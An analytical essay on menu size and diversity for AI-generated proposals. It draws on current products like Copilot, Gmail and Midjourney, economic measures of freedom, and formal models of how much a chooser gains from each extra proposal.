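# How many AI proposals to show a person, and how different they should be

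## What is decided before a person chooses

Many AI systems make proposals and leave the decision to a person. A mail program offers replies to a message, a code editor offers the next few lines, an image tool offers pictures to work on further, and a streaming service offers films. The person accepts one, with or without changes, or rejects them all. By then, the software and the people who set it up have determined how many proposals there are and how different they are from each other.

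The *generator* is the system that produces candidate proposals and selects which ones to show the person, called the *chooser*. The *menu* is the set of proposals the chooser sees at one time and can choose from, and the *menu size*, *k*, is the number of proposals on it. For example, an editor that shows a single line of suggested code has *k* = 1, and a mail program with three suggested replies has *k* = 3.

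Before the chooser sees anything, the generator typically makes or fetches a pool of candidates, throws most of them away, puts the rest in order and displays them. Most companies keep the details to themselves. The social network X is an exception: in January 2026, as PPC Land (2026) reported, it published the code that determines which posts reach its For You feed. The commentator codepointer, in *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, walks through that code. One component fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another uses machine learning to find relevant posts across the whole platform. Further components attach data to each candidate, such as engagement statistics, and then scorers and filters cut the pool down. (The candidates here are other people's posts and not machine-written text. For the reader that makes little difference, since a post that a filter has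 removed is not there to pick.)

The same thing happens on a smaller scale in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that works inside a programmer's editor. Copilot compares each suggestion with publicly available code and, according to GitHub, may discard a match, depending on a policy setting for the account or organisation. GitHub warns that this check can leave users with few suggestions or none. A programmer who sees no suggestion can't easily tell whether Copilot generated nothing or generated something and discarded it.

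The number of proposals on a menu can overstate how much choice a person has. In an undated post titled *Stupid Feature*, a user of OpenAI's forum complained that ChatGPT had shown two answers and asked which was better, when the only visible difference was a capital letter at the start of one of them. This single anecdote doesn't show how often this happens, but it illustrates *near-duplicates*, which are proposals whose differences do not matter to the chooser. Whether two proposals are near-duplicates therefore depends on who is choosing. For example, a one-word difference between two drafts of a contract does not matter to someone checking the spelling, but may matter a great deal to the person who has to pay.

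Two more terms concern the chooser. *Perception noise* is the random error in the chooser's judgement of how good each proposal is. Suppose one proposal is worth 7 points to the chooser and another 6, and each judgement is equally likely to be a point too low, exactly right or a point too high. If the chooser takes whichever looks better and tosses a coin over ties, they will pick the worse proposal two times in nine. *Examination cost* is the time and attention it takes to read and weigh one more proposal. A two-word reply takes only a glance, but even a small amount of code takes longer to examine. In *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, Microsoft's guide to using Copilot in the editor Visual Studio Code, the learner accepts a tiny function that adds up a list of numbers, then runs it on three lists to check the sums.

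### Defaults in current products

The makers of these tools have settled on quite different menus.

Copilot shows one suggestion by default (*k* = 1), as dimmed "ghost text" at the cursor. The programmer presses Tab to accept it or Escape to dismiss it, and can also accept just the next word. There may be alternatives, but the programmer has to hover over the suggestion and step through them. In some editors, according to GitHub, programmers who know the keyboard shortcut (Ctrl+Enter in Visual Studio Code) can open a longer set in a separate tab. A newer function called next edit suggestions proposes both where in the file to make a change and what to change. Programmers can also hand whole tasks to coding agents, and may run several on one task and compare the results.

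Microsoft's mail program Outlook has two menu sizes. Microsoft's *Use intelligent technology in Outlook on the web and Outlook.com* describes a single text prediction that appears while the user is typing and disappears if the user keeps going. When a message comes in, the web version suggests three replies. Microsoft gives the same number for the new and classic desktop versions, and no number for the phone apps. A plausible reason for the difference in menu size is that comparing options takes effort, and someone in the middle of a sentence does not want to stop to do it, whereas someone who has just read a message has already stopped. Outlook suggests replies only when the message "can be answered with a short response", so the software assesses the message before it offers a menu.

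The number of replies Gmail suggests is harder to pin down, and descriptions of it go out of date quickly. The original Smart Reply feature, from 2017, suggested three quick responses, and claims that Gmail offers three replies describe that version. Google (2024) then announced a version built on its Gemini models, with longer replies that take in the whole email thread, and described the menu only as "a few response options". Users could hover over each one for a preview, which is useful for longer replies. In January 2026 Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* introduced Suggested Replies as an update to the older feature. Google's current instructions give no number. They refer to "a relevant response", but they also tell users who want to send feedback to swipe along the suggested replies, so there can evidently be more than one.

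The change in content may matter more than the change in number. For subscribers to eligible plans, Gmail now drafts replies in the tone of the user's past emails and fills in details such as flight times. Users can see which emails Gemini drew on but cannot edit that list. However the short replies are selected, drafts that all imitate the same person and draw on the same facts could easily be less varied than three stock phrases that include a negative reply. Google does not report how much the drafts differ.

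Image tools show more at once. Midjourney, a service that makes pictures from written prompts, produces four images by default. Buttons labelled U1 to U4 let the user separate their favourite from the other three. Google Cloud's *Imagen 4* also lists four as the most images that Google's model will return per request, though this is a limit for developers rather than a default for users.

Midjourney separates the number of images from how different they are. A setting called chaos, or variety, runs from 0 to 100 and defaults to 0, the least varied setting. According to Midjourney's *Chaos / Variety*, raising it makes the four images look less alike, but at high values they may not follow the prompt as closely. The user can therefore make the proposals more varied while keeping *k* = 4.

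The number of candidates can also change when each one takes less computing time to produce. Midjourney's *Draft & Conversational Modes* describes Draft Mode, a mode for trying out ideas, which returned four images per prompt in version 7 and returns 24 in version 8.1. The batch of 24 takes 0.4 minutes of computing time on a graphics processor, or one second per image. (Version 8.2 has been the default since 24 July 2026, according to Blake Crosley's *AI Image Generation*, a private guide, which lists Draft Mode as working there too.) Each draft is 512 pixels on each side, so the user gets six times as many pictures but less detail to judge each of them by. Computing time per image has fallen a lot, but the time a person needs to look at each image presumably has not.

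Streaming services are at the far end, where the menu is a long ranked list. Netflix uses viewing history, members with similar tastes and facts about each title to estimate how likely a member is to enjoy it. It then picks the rows on the home page, the titles within each row and their order, with the strongest recommendations at the top and on the left (on the right for members who use Arabic or Hebrew). Streaming services also choose the picture for each title in advance, as Quartz points out. Netflix gives no menu size, and the number isn't obvious, since a member who scrolls sees a new menu every few seconds. Order limits what members see, much as *k* does in a mail program, because few people will get to a film in the fortieth row even though it is on offer.

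According to Netflix, a new member can name a few favourite titles to start the recommendations, and a member who skips this step gets a "diverse and popular" set instead. So Netflix deliberately varies its proposals when it knows least about the person. Once the member starts watching, Netflix bases its recommendations on their viewing history.

Makers state these numbers in their user guides without explaining them, and for a long time researchers offered little explanation either. In *The Effect of Multiple Replies for Natural Language Generation Chatbots*, a position paper published some months before ChatGPT was released, Chen (2022) observed that some language applications show several outputs and others only one, and that there was little research on which situations call for several. Chen proposed a decision model for designers.

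### What is left for the person

When choosing was a small part of the work, deciding which proposals to show was a minor matter of interface design. A person writing a letter makes hundreds of decisions, and a suggested closing phrase affects one of them. If they instead pick from three finished letters, they make only that one decision, plus any edits. As AI systems take over more of the drafting, coding and planning, choosing among their proposals may become much of what a person still contributes, and choosing alone can't produce a better result than the best proposal shown.

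People can go beyond the options they are shown. A Copilot user can keep typing, a Midjourney user can rewrite the prompt, and a Netflix member can search the entire catalogue. But this takes effort, and the figures companies have released suggest that people rely heavily on what they are shown. Quartz notes that Netflix has publicly said recommendations drive about 80 percent of what people watch on the service. Google's Help Me Write tool drafts text from a prompt. Fortune (2026) cites internal company data in which 70 percent of the enterprise users who used it in Google Docs or Gmail took the suggestion.

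Both figures are weak evidence. They come from companies with something to sell, and the second counts users who took a suggestion, so 70 percent is much easier to reach than if it counted suggestions taken. Uptake would also be high if the proposals were excellent, and a person who accepts a draft that says exactly what they meant has lost nothing. Still, the figures make it plausible that what a menu offers often ends up in the outcome, so it is worth asking how to put a menu together.

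The head of an outpatient clinic might ask an AI assistant how to shorten waiting times for an appointment. The assistant might suggest ten versions of a reminder system, such as a text message the day before, two text messages, an email with a button to confirm, or an automated call. All ten work in the same way, by getting more patients to turn up so that fewer slots are wasted. Or it might suggest three plans that work in different ways. The clinic could open for longer hours, a nurse could speak to patients by telephone first and book in only those who need to be seen (telephone triage), or the doctors could schedule fewer follow-up visits and give the freed slots to new patients.

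Whether the first menu (*k* = 10) or the second (*k* = 3) is better depends on facts about the clinic that the assistant may not have. If hardly any patients miss appointments, all ten reminders are about equally useless, and the head's choice among them settles little beyond the wording of a message. She would do better with the three plans. Which one she should choose depends on things she knows and the assistant doesn't: whether there is money for evening staff, whether she has a nurse to spare, and how her doctors feel about letting go of follow-ups. But if one patient in five fails to turn up, a reminder system may be what the clinic needs, and none of the three plans includes one. The menu of ten would let her find the version her patients will read.

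The three plans also leave her with a larger and harder decision than the ten reminders do. She can skim the reminders and judge them fairly well, because she can see each text message in full. To judge a plan for longer opening hours, she needs a budget and some awkward conversations with staff, and even then her estimate of its effect on waiting times could be badly off. In the terms above, the three plans have a higher examination cost per proposal and more perception noise.

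Does a menu of a few deliberately different proposals give a person more control than a menu of many similar ones, and if so, under what conditions? Control here means how much the outcome depends on what that person wants.

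## What it means to control an outcome by choosing from a menu

Economists have tried since at least the early 1980s to measure how much freedom a set of options gives the person choosing from it. The ten reminders would give the head of the clinic more freedom than the three plans by some of their measures, and less by others.

### Counting, diversity and value

The simplest measure is the number of options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) showed that anyone who accepts three plausible rules has to use it. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, restates the rules roughly as follows:

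- *Anonymity*: all menus with a single option give the same freedom, whatever the option is.
- *Strict monotonicity*: a menu of two options gives more freedom than either option alone.
- *Independence*: adding the same new option to two menus does not change which of them gives more freedom, and neither does removing an option they share.

The proof starts from anonymity, which implies that the menu {a} gives as much freedom as {c}. Adding b to both, {a, b} gives as much as {b, c} by independence. Anonymity also implies that {b} gives as much as {d}, so by independence {b, c} gives as much as {c, d}. Therefore {a, b} and {c, d} give equal freedom, although they share no options. Swapping one option at a time shows that any two menus of the same size give equal freedom. Since each extra option adds freedom, a longer menu always gives more, so the ten reminders give more freedom than the three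 plans. Pattanaik and Xu call this rule the "naive principle".

It goes wrong when options are near-duplicates. If one menu offers only a text message and another offers only longer opening hours, they are equal under anonymity. If the same slightly reworded text message is then added to both, they are still equal under independence, even though the head of the clinic has two copies of the same idea on the first menu and a real choice on the second. Strict monotonicity has the same problem because it counts the reworded message as extra freedom.

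Foster weakened the rules to find out which matters most. When he required only that an extra option never reduce freedom, two rankings satisfied the rules, one that counts options and one that treats all menus as equal. When he also dropped the half of independence about removing options, the rules allowed rankings that count options up to a cap, so a fourth option might add freedom while a fifth adds none. A cap is an attractive idea for a menu, but every option below it still counts the same, which Foster attributes to anonymity.

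An obvious fix is to measure how different the options are. The economist Martin Weitzman, in *On Diversity* (1992), built a measure from distances. Members are added to a collection one at a time, and each new member contributes its distance from the nearest one already there. The collection's diversity is the largest total that any order of adding them gives. Suppose any two reminders are 0.1 apart and any two plans are 1 apart. Starting from one reminder, adding nine more contributes 0.9. Starting from one plan, adding two more contributes 2, so the three plans are more diverse than the ten reminders.

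*A Theory of Diversity* (Nehring and Puppe, 2002) defines the diversity of a set as the sum of the values of all attributes that at least one member has. Nehring and Puppe had biological species in mind, but the definition works for anything, and in their handbook chapter *Diversity* they ask whether BMW's range of cars is more diverse than that of Mercedes-Benz. All ten reminders have the attribute "gets more patients to turn up", which counts only once, so after the first reminder, the other nine add only the value of their small differences. Each of the three plans has a major attribute that the other two lack, so each adds that attribute's value to the total.

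Both measures need somebody to set the distances or the values. If tone, length and language all count as valuable attributes, ten reminders could easily score as more diverse than three plans. The measures can reflect the head's control only if the values are hers, and the assistant doesn't know her values. Options can also be varied without being useful. Closing on Mondays, turning away new patients and moving the clinic to another town are three very different plans, and she would want none of them.

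Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, understands positive freedom as a person's actual ability to achieve things of value. On this view, a bad option adds little freedom, however different it is from the rest. Standard economics values a set of options by the one the person picks, so removing all the others does not reduce the set's value. Sen grants that removing them may leave the person's interests untouched, but replies that it does not follow that the person is as free as before.

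Foster describes a more practical reason to value unchosen options, which is that nobody may know in advance what the person will prefer. He ranks one menu at least as high as another only if its best option is at least as good under every preference the person might have. This rule can't rank the clinic's menus, because the reminders are better if missed appointments are the problem and the plans are better if something else is.

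Kenneth Arrow's method, which Foster describes, compares menus by their *expected utility of selection*. It gives each possible preference a probability and averages the value of the menu's best option across those preferences. Suppose the right remedy shortens the wait by ten days and any other by two, and that one of the three plans is right whenever reminders are not. If there is a one in four chance that the clinic needs reminders, the menu of plans is worth eight days on average and the menu of reminders four. The two menus are worth the same if the chance is one in two.

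Foster adds that if every possible ranking of the options is equally likely, Arrow's method can reduce to counting them. This helps explain why counting goes wrong. Counting suits someone we know so little about that her liking one text message is no evidence that she would like another.

### Who actually decides

All of these measures are based on the options on the menu and assume that the person is able to choose among them. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, doubt this assumption. They distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions.

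In their model a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) face at least three projects that look alike at first. Each can spend effort on finding out what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. Her favourite project is worth *B* to her. His favourite is worth α*B* to her on average, where α is a number up to 1 that describes how well their interests agree. She has formal authority, so she can always overrule him. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If she isn't and he is, she approves whatever he proposes, because some of the projects are bad enough to make guessing a worse idea. Before the cost of her effort, she can expect

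*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

Suppose the head of the clinic is the principal and the AI assistant is the agent. She learns what the plans are worth 20 percent of the time (*E* = 0.2), the assistant learns this 90 percent of the time (*e* = 0.9), α is 0.5 and *B* is 10. She can expect 2 + 3.6 = 5.6. She makes the decision herself in 20 percent of cases, approves the assistant's favourite in 72 percent, and does nothing in the remaining 8 percent. If α rises to 1 and nothing else changes, she can expect 9.2 but still makes only 20 percent of the decisions, so a person can be served well while controlling little.

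In practice she would probably control even less, because α also affects how hard she looks. In the model, her gain from becoming informed is (1 − α*e*)*B*, which is 5.5 when α is 0.5 and 1 when α is 1. The better the assistant's proposals suit her, the less reason she has to check them. Overload and urgency have a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside examiners who get involved only once a thesis is finished and then usually have to accept it.

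This is a theory of firms, without data, and parts of it apply poorly to AI proposals. Much of the paper is about subordinates who stop looking for good projects when the boss interferes, which is of little concern with software. The agent also recommends one project, whereas a menu lets the principal compare several. Even an uninformed principal has some power if the agent can prove what he knows, because she can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled out the projects that would harm her.

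The distinction between real and formal authority is still useful for the clinic, and it counts against the three plans. The head can judge the ten reminders for herself, so she has real authority over them, though they are a small matter. She has formal authority over the choice of plan, which matters more, but unless she does the work needed to judge the plans, she may simply take whichever one the assistant recommends.

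### Control as information

We therefore need a measure that counts options only to the extent that the person can use them to make a difference. Rommeswinkel (2021), in *Measuring Freedom in Games*, proposes one and illustrates it with the buses of Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s. When a driver told a Black passenger to give up her seat, she had a legal right to refuse, but the few women who did went to jail, and almost everyone yielded. Counting yielding and refusing as two options because both were legal would overstate her freedom, so Rommeswinkel looks at what people in a given role do and what happens to them as a result.

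His measure is the *mutual information* between a person's strategies and the outcomes, or how much knowing the strategy reduces our uncertainty about the outcome. It equals the variety of outcomes that occur (their *entropy*) minus the variety that remains, on average, once we know the person's strategy. That remaining variety is due to other people or to luck. With perfect control it is zero, and the measure equals the entropy of the outcomes, which Suppes (1996), in *The nature and measurement of freedom*, had already proposed as a measure of freedom. If all the outcomes are also equally likely, ranking menus by entropy is the same as ranking them by counting. So counting is right in the special case where the options are truly distinct and equally likely, and the person never selects one by mistake. *Neutral freedom and freedom as control* also allows for imperfect control, by modelling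 a choice as a choice among lotteries.

For AI menus, we should replace strategies with wants and measure how much information the final pick carries about what the chooser wanted. The original measure doesn't capture mistakes, because a person who clicks on the second proposal gets it even if they misjudged it and would have been happier with the third. Rommeswinkel uses strategies because they can be learned from behaviour, whereas wants can't be observed, so the changed measure is harder to apply.

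The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A menu of *k* proposals allows at most log₂ *k* bits: 1 bit for two proposals, 1.58 for three and 3.32 for ten. Mistakes reduce this. Suppose each proposal is equally likely to be the one the chooser wants, the chooser picks it with probability *p*, and mistakes fall evenly on the other proposals. The control in bits is then

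log₂ *k* + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ [(1 − *p*) / (*k* − 1)].

| Correct picks | Bits from three proposals | Bits from ten proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.58 | 3.32 |
| 80% | 0.66 | 1.97 |
| 60% | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| 48% | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.00 | 0.22 |

A person who picks correctly from three proposals 80 percent of the time has 0.66 bits of control, three times as much as a person who picks correctly from ten only 30 percent of the time. This comparison favors short menus, but it depends on a steep fall in accuracy. If all ten proposals are really different, a person choosing among them needs to pick correctly only about 48 percent of the time to have more control than the person who picks correctly from three 80 percent of the time.

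Different proposals often don't lead to different outcomes. Rommeswinkel treats outcomes as the same if the difference between them is irrelevant to the person, and points out that every measure of freedom depends on which outcomes one counts as different. In a clinic where hardly any patients miss appointments, all ten reminders lead to practically the same waiting times. They count as one outcome, so choosing among them gives the head log₂ 1 = 0 bits of control over waiting times, however carefully the head reads them.

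The result is different if one patient in five fails to turn up. Suppose she cares only whether a reminder reaches patients without a mobile phone or email, as an automated call does. The ten reminders then amount to two outcomes, which allow up to 1 bit. She can easily tell a call from a text message, so she may well get the whole bit. From the three plans she gets 0.66 bits if she is right 80 percent of the time, and only 0.21 if she is right 60 percent of the time, which is quite possible because the plans are hard to judge. By this measure, the "similar" menu can give her more control than the three plans.

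Two features of the measure make that result less dramatic than it sounds. First, a bit about the type of reminder counts as much as a bit about how the whole clinic works, because Rommeswinkel's measure ignores what the outcomes are, and he accounts for their value separately. Second, mutual information increases with any dependence between what people want and what they pick, even if they pick wrongly. By the formula above, a chooser who *never* picks the right one of three proposals still has 0.58 bits, because each pick rules out one proposal as the one they wanted. It is therefore best to consider bits together with the share of correct picks and the value of the proposals.

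An experimenter could estimate real control by giving people different goals, showing them all the same menu and checking whether their results differ according to the goal. A questionnaire is enough to measure how much control people feel they have, but this can be higher or lower than their real control. The head of a clinic where every patient already turns up might spend an hour choosing among ten text messages and report that she was fully in charge, although no message could raise attendance. If she glanced at a menu, saw the triage plan she already wanted and signed it, she might report feeling like a rubber stamp, although her choice got her the plan she wanted. Surveys in which users say they feel in control are therefore weak evidence that they control the outcome.

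### The argument in six premises

With real control understood as dependence on wants, the argument for a few deliberately different proposals goes as follows.

1. A person controls an outcome to the degree that it depends on what they want.
2. Near-duplicates add no control.
3. Each added proposal costs attention and makes the chooser less likely to pick the right one.
4. A system can find proposals that differ in what the chooser cares about, at little loss of quality.
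5. People choose at least as well from such a menu as from a longer menu of similar proposals.
6. Whoever composes the menu does not use it to steer the chooser.

Therefore, a few deliberately different proposals give a person more real control than many similar ones.

Premise 2 follows from premise 1 and the definition of near-duplicates, so no experiment is needed to establish it. But we still have to check how many of the proposals on real menus are near-duplicates for the people who see them.

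It is easy to assume either premise 3 or its opposite without checking. Foster notes in a footnote that the case for larger sets of options presumes that the extra burden of deciding does not outweigh the benefit. That burden depends on the task, and it has to be weighed against the chance that the extra proposal is better than all the others. The table also shows that, unless many of the ten proposals are near-duplicates, the shorter menu is better only if accuracy falls drastically.

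Premises 4 and 5 can fail separately. A system might produce three plans that differ in the right ways, but the head might be unable to tell which one suits her clinic. Or she might judge plans very well but be given three that differ only in their headings.

The argument includes Premise 6 because a shorter menu leaves more of the selection to the generator. Foster's example is Jill, a graduate who becomes a teacher. She would have preferred civil engineering, but her society considers it unsuitable for women and removed it from her options before she chose. Her choice among the remaining occupations may have matched her preferences perfectly.

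### Where the wants come from

The best objection to premise 1 is that an outcome can depend on a person's wants even when somebody else has shaped those wants. Foster varies the story of Jill so that people in her village press her to go along with a local chieftain's preferences. If the pressure works, she wants to teach, and she teaches. Sen describes a man with a disability who has come to terms with it and takes pleasure in small mercies. He has what he wants but still can't move about freely. An AI assistant could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. If it has shown the head of the clinic only reminder systems for a year, she may now think of asking only for a better reminder. She will then pick very accurately from the ten reminders and score highly on any measure that compares her pick with her wants.

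One reply is to judge her control by the wants she had before she saw any proposals. That deals with the crude cases, but it also counts learning as a loss of control. She might read the plan for fewer follow-ups, realise that follow-up visits fill her doctors' days, and want something she had never considered. Most people would say the menu had helped her. We could instead judge her control by the wants she would have after seeing a wide range of proposals and thinking them over. This seems closer to the truth, but nobody can observe those wants, so it is of little use in an experiment.

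A related worry is that an assistant could read her wants perfectly and act without asking. The outcome would then depend completely on her wants, even though she had done nothing. Philosophers disagree about how much her inaction matters. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, discusses G. A. Cohen's complaint that Sen has an "athletic" image of the person, as if a life had value only so far as people actively choose most of what is in it. Someone who shares Cohen's view may be content with the mind-reading assistant, while someone who thinks control requires doing something will say she has no control. This disagreement doesn't affect the comparison between the two clinic menus, since she makes the final pick from both.

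Premise 1 is therefore too strong as a full definition of control. It is much harder to deny the weaker claim that a person did not control an outcome if it would have been the same whatever she wanted. We can compare two menus by holding her wants fixed and asking which menu makes the outcome follow them more closely. That comparison no longer works if one of the menus changes what she wants. We then have to ask how it changed her mind, including whether she learned something or was worn down.

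## How much one more proposal is worth

If we hold the chooser's wants fixed, we can calculate how much better she does by choosing from a menu than by taking one of its proposals at random. This difference is how much her judgement contributes. It is zero if she picks at random or if all the proposals are equally good for her.

The calculation needs four quantities: the menu size *k*, the similarity ρ, the perception noise *s*, and the spread σ in the quality of the proposals the generator might make. Quality means how good a proposal is for the particular chooser. If quality is normally distributed, about two in three proposals lie within σ of the average. The noise *s* is the spread of the chooser's errors in judging quality, in the same units as σ.

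### What choosing adds

A proposal's quality has one part common to the whole menu and one part specific to that proposal. The common part is low for all ten reminders, for example, if the clinic's patients already turn up. The specific part includes things like how clearly a text message is worded. By the definition of similarity, the common part accounts for a share ρ of the variance σ², so the specific part has variance σ²(1 − ρ). The chooser gets the common part whichever proposal she takes, so she can gain from choosing only through the specific part.

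If she judges perfectly, she gains the amount by which the best own part on the menu exceeds the average one. Statisticians have tabulated this amount for a bell curve with a spread of 1, and we can call it *e*(*k*) for *k* proposals. It is 0 for one proposal, 0.56 for two, 0.85 for three, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. The second proposal adds 0.56 and the twentieth about 0.02. The own parts have a spread of σ√(1 − ρ), so her gain is σ√(1 − ρ) × *e*(*k*).

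A real chooser sees each own part plus an error. What she sees has a variance of σ²(1 − ρ) + *s*², and the proposal that looks best to her looks better than average by *e*(*k*) times the square root of this. Some of that lead is luck, because a proposal she happens to overrate is more likely to come out on top. On average, the real share of the lead is the share of the variance that comes from quality, σ²(1 − ρ) / (σ²(1 − ρ) + *s*²). Multiplying the apparent lead by the real share gives the expected gain over a random pick:

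*e*(*k*) · σ²(1 − ρ) / √(σ²(1 − ρ) + *s*²).

When σ = 1 and *s* = 0.5, the best-looking of three unrelated proposals (ρ = 0) appears 0.95 better than average, and 80 percent of that advantage is real, so the chooser gains 0.76. The best-looking of twenty proposals at ρ = 0.9 appears 1.10 better than average, but only 29 percent of that advantage is real, so she gains 0.32. She gains less than half as much from the twenty, even though the proposal she picks looks better. This is one way a chooser can feel more in control than she is.

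The three unrelated proposals are therefore the better set to show unless their average quality is lower by more than 0.44. That is a large drop, since a proposal 0.44 below average is better than only a third of those the generator might make. But the result depends on the twenty being very similar. Ignoring the effort of examining them, twenty proposals beat three unrelated ones of the same average quality when ρ is below about 0.7.

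Going from ρ = 0 to ρ = 0.9 cuts the spread of the own parts by about two thirds, but with this much noise it cuts the gain by four fifths, because the differences between proposals shrink while the chooser's errors stay the same size. At ρ = 1 there are no differences to find, so better judgement doesn't help. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) likewise predicts that when several language models write answers and a selector picks one, the selector's quality should have no effect if the models are all alike. Its results for uniform teams were close to chance, which fits that prediction.

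### The cost of looking

In this model, a longer menu never lowers the expected gain, so a menu can be too long only because of the effort of reading it. The table gives the expected gain for σ = 1 and *s* = 0.5, and the best menu size if examining each proposal after the first subtracts 0.1 from the gain.

| Similarity | 2 proposals | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | Best size at a cost of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
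| ρ = 0 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.38 | 1.67 | 5 |
| ρ = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 1.08 | 4 |
| ρ = 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 1 |

If we assume that a proposal must add more than 0.1 to be worth reading, the chooser should stop at five unrelated proposals, because the fifth adds 0.12 and the sixth only 0.09. When proposals are very similar, even the second falls just short, at 0.095. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 raises the best number to nine for unrelated proposals and two for very similar ones. Noise in the chooser's judgment lowers the best number, so with the threshold at 0.1, someone who judges unrelated proposals with *s* = 2 should see three instead of five.

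How the effort of reviewing proposals grows with their number matters even more than how large it is. Assuming the same effort for each proposal makes sense for plans that the chooser must read from start to finish. If she can discard half the menu at a glance, it would be more natural to add a fixed amount of effort each time the menu doubles in length. If that amount is 0.1, one proposal is still the best menu size when ρ = 0.9, but with unrelated proposals even the thousandth would be worth adding.

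*Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) uses this second kind of cost in a model of an AI shopping assistant. The shopper can also tell the assistant more about what she wants, an option the gain formula omits, but this takes effort too. The less she says, the more recommendations the assistant needs, and that number grows exponentially with the number of product features that matter. For 15 features and plausible costs, the paper puts the best menu at 15 items, although its stated growth rule and exponent give nine or ten.

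Dong and colleagues also find that a short menu can be too varied. An assistant does better to draw items closer to what the shopper asked for than to match its uncertainty by drawing each item with the probability that it is her favourite. If it can show only one item, it should show exactly what she described, and it should vary the items more as the menu grows. However, their assistant draws each item independently. A generator that picks three items to complement each other might do better, but their model doesn't cover that case.

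### Where the formula can mislead

Quality may not follow a bell curve. A batch of slogans or pictures may contain one brilliant entry and many acceptable ones. Suppose one proposal in twenty is a hit, the others are equally ordinary, and the value of a hit is scaled so that the proposals' own parts have the same spread as before. A chooser who always recognises a hit then gains 0.42 from three unrelated proposals and 0.86 from twenty with ρ = 0.9. With a bell curve and the same perfect judgement, she would gain 0.85 from the three and 0.59 from the twenty. So when hits are rare, twenty similar proposals can be worth more than three unrelated ones, which is a good reason for an image tool to show two dozen rough drafts.

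*Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) restates a bound that Aven published in 1985 on how far the best of several random quantities can exceed their average, whatever the shape of the distribution. The bound subtracts whatever the quantities have in common. For equally similar proposals, it is σ√(1 − ρ) times (*k* − 1)/√*k*, so similarity limits the gain in the same way as it does under a bell curve. But the bound is much looser for long menus. Its last factor is 1.15 for three proposals and 4.25 for twenty, while the corresponding factor for the bell curve is 0.85 and 1.87.

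Noise may also grow with the difference between proposals, since the head of the clinic can judge reminders more easily than plans. Suppose she judges the ten reminders with *s* = 0.1 and the three plans with *s* = 2. At ρ = 0.9, the reminders gain her 0.46, while the plans gain her only 0.38 even though they are unrelated. The reminders gain her more only if the gap in noise is large. If she judges them with *s* = 0.5, the noise for the plans has to exceed 3.

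A third assumption, which may not hold, is that noise stays the same however long the menu is. Under this assumption, a chooser with a longer menu is more likely to miss the very best proposal, but her expected result still improves because what she picks instead is usually good. In an experiment in *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), the language model gpt-5.6-luna had to find the cheapest home on a list in which every home met the requirements. It succeeded 93.7 percent of the time with 10 listings, 57.1 percent with 40 and 53.5 percent with 80. The median rent of the homes it chose rose from $1,909 with 10 listings to $2,248 with 40, although the cheapest home cost about $1,800 in both cases. The longer list made the result worse, which can't happen under the formula. Because the chooser was a language model, the experiment isn't evidence of how people cope with long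 lists. But it shows the need to check whether the chosen option gets worse, as well as whether the chooser misses the best one more often.

Finally, the formula assumes that the chooser takes one proposal unchanged. If she can edit, a proposal that is nearly right may be worth almost as much as one that is exactly right, and it matters less which she starts from. If she can combine proposals, different ones are more useful. The clinic could introduce telephone triage and also cut follow-up visits, whereas combining ten proposals for reminders would still produce only a reminder system. But in *When Agents Disagree*, picking one answer beat blending them all in each of 42 tasks. Software did the blending there, though, and a person who knows which parts of each plan she likes may do much better.

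### A shortlist from a generator that makes mistakes

So far the generator has drawn proposals at random, but most generators rank their candidates and show the top few. In *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) ask when a ranked shortlist and a person do better together than either would alone. In their model, an algorithm ranks *n* items and passes its top *k* to a person, who ranks those herself and picks her first choice. Both make mistakes in ranking, and the aim is to pick the best of the *n* items. With *k* = 1 the algorithm decides alone, and with *k* = *n* the person does.

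The *Mallows model*, a standard description of noisy rankings, represents the mistakes. It counts the pairs of items that a ranking puts in the wrong order. If the true order is 1, 2, 3, the ranking 2, 1, 3 has one pair wrong, and 3, 2, 1 has all three wrong. The probability of a ranking is proportional to e^(−φ*d*), where *d* is the number of wrong pairs and φ is the accuracy of whoever is ranking. At φ = 1, each extra wrong pair makes a ranking about 2.7 times less likely. With three items and φ = 1, the correct order comes up 49 percent of the time, and the best item is in first place 66.5 percent of the time.

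Suppose the algorithm and the person both have φ = 1, and the algorithm shows the person two of three items. In 66.5 percent of cases it shows the best and second-best items, and she picks the best one 73 percent of the time. In 24.5 percent of cases it shows the best and the worst, which are easier to tell apart, and she picks the best one 84 percent of the time. In the remaining 9 percent it leaves out the best item, so she can't pick it. Together they choose the best item 69.3 percent of the time, compared with 66.5 percent for either alone.

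Donahue and colleagues prove that, for any number of items above two, a shortlist of exactly two beats either party alone whenever the algorithm and the person are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently. The proof pairs each good case with exactly one bad case. In a good case, the algorithm ranks the best item second, and the person picks it over the algorithm's favourite. Swapping those two items in both rankings gives the bad case, in which the algorithm ranks the best item first but the person picks the other. The swap corrects exactly one wrongly ordered pair in the algorithm's ranking and adds at least one to the person's, so the bad case is never more likely than the good one.

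The blunder is sometimes much less likely than the rescue. Suppose the algorithm ranks the items 3, 1, 2 and the person ranks them 1, 2, 3. The two rankings have two wrong pairs in total, and she picks item 1, which is the rescue. Swapping items 1 and 3 in both rankings gives the algorithm 1, 3, 2 and the person 3, 2, 1. There are now four wrong pairs in total, and she picks item 3, which is the blunder. At φ = 1 the rescue is more than seven times as likely as the blunder.

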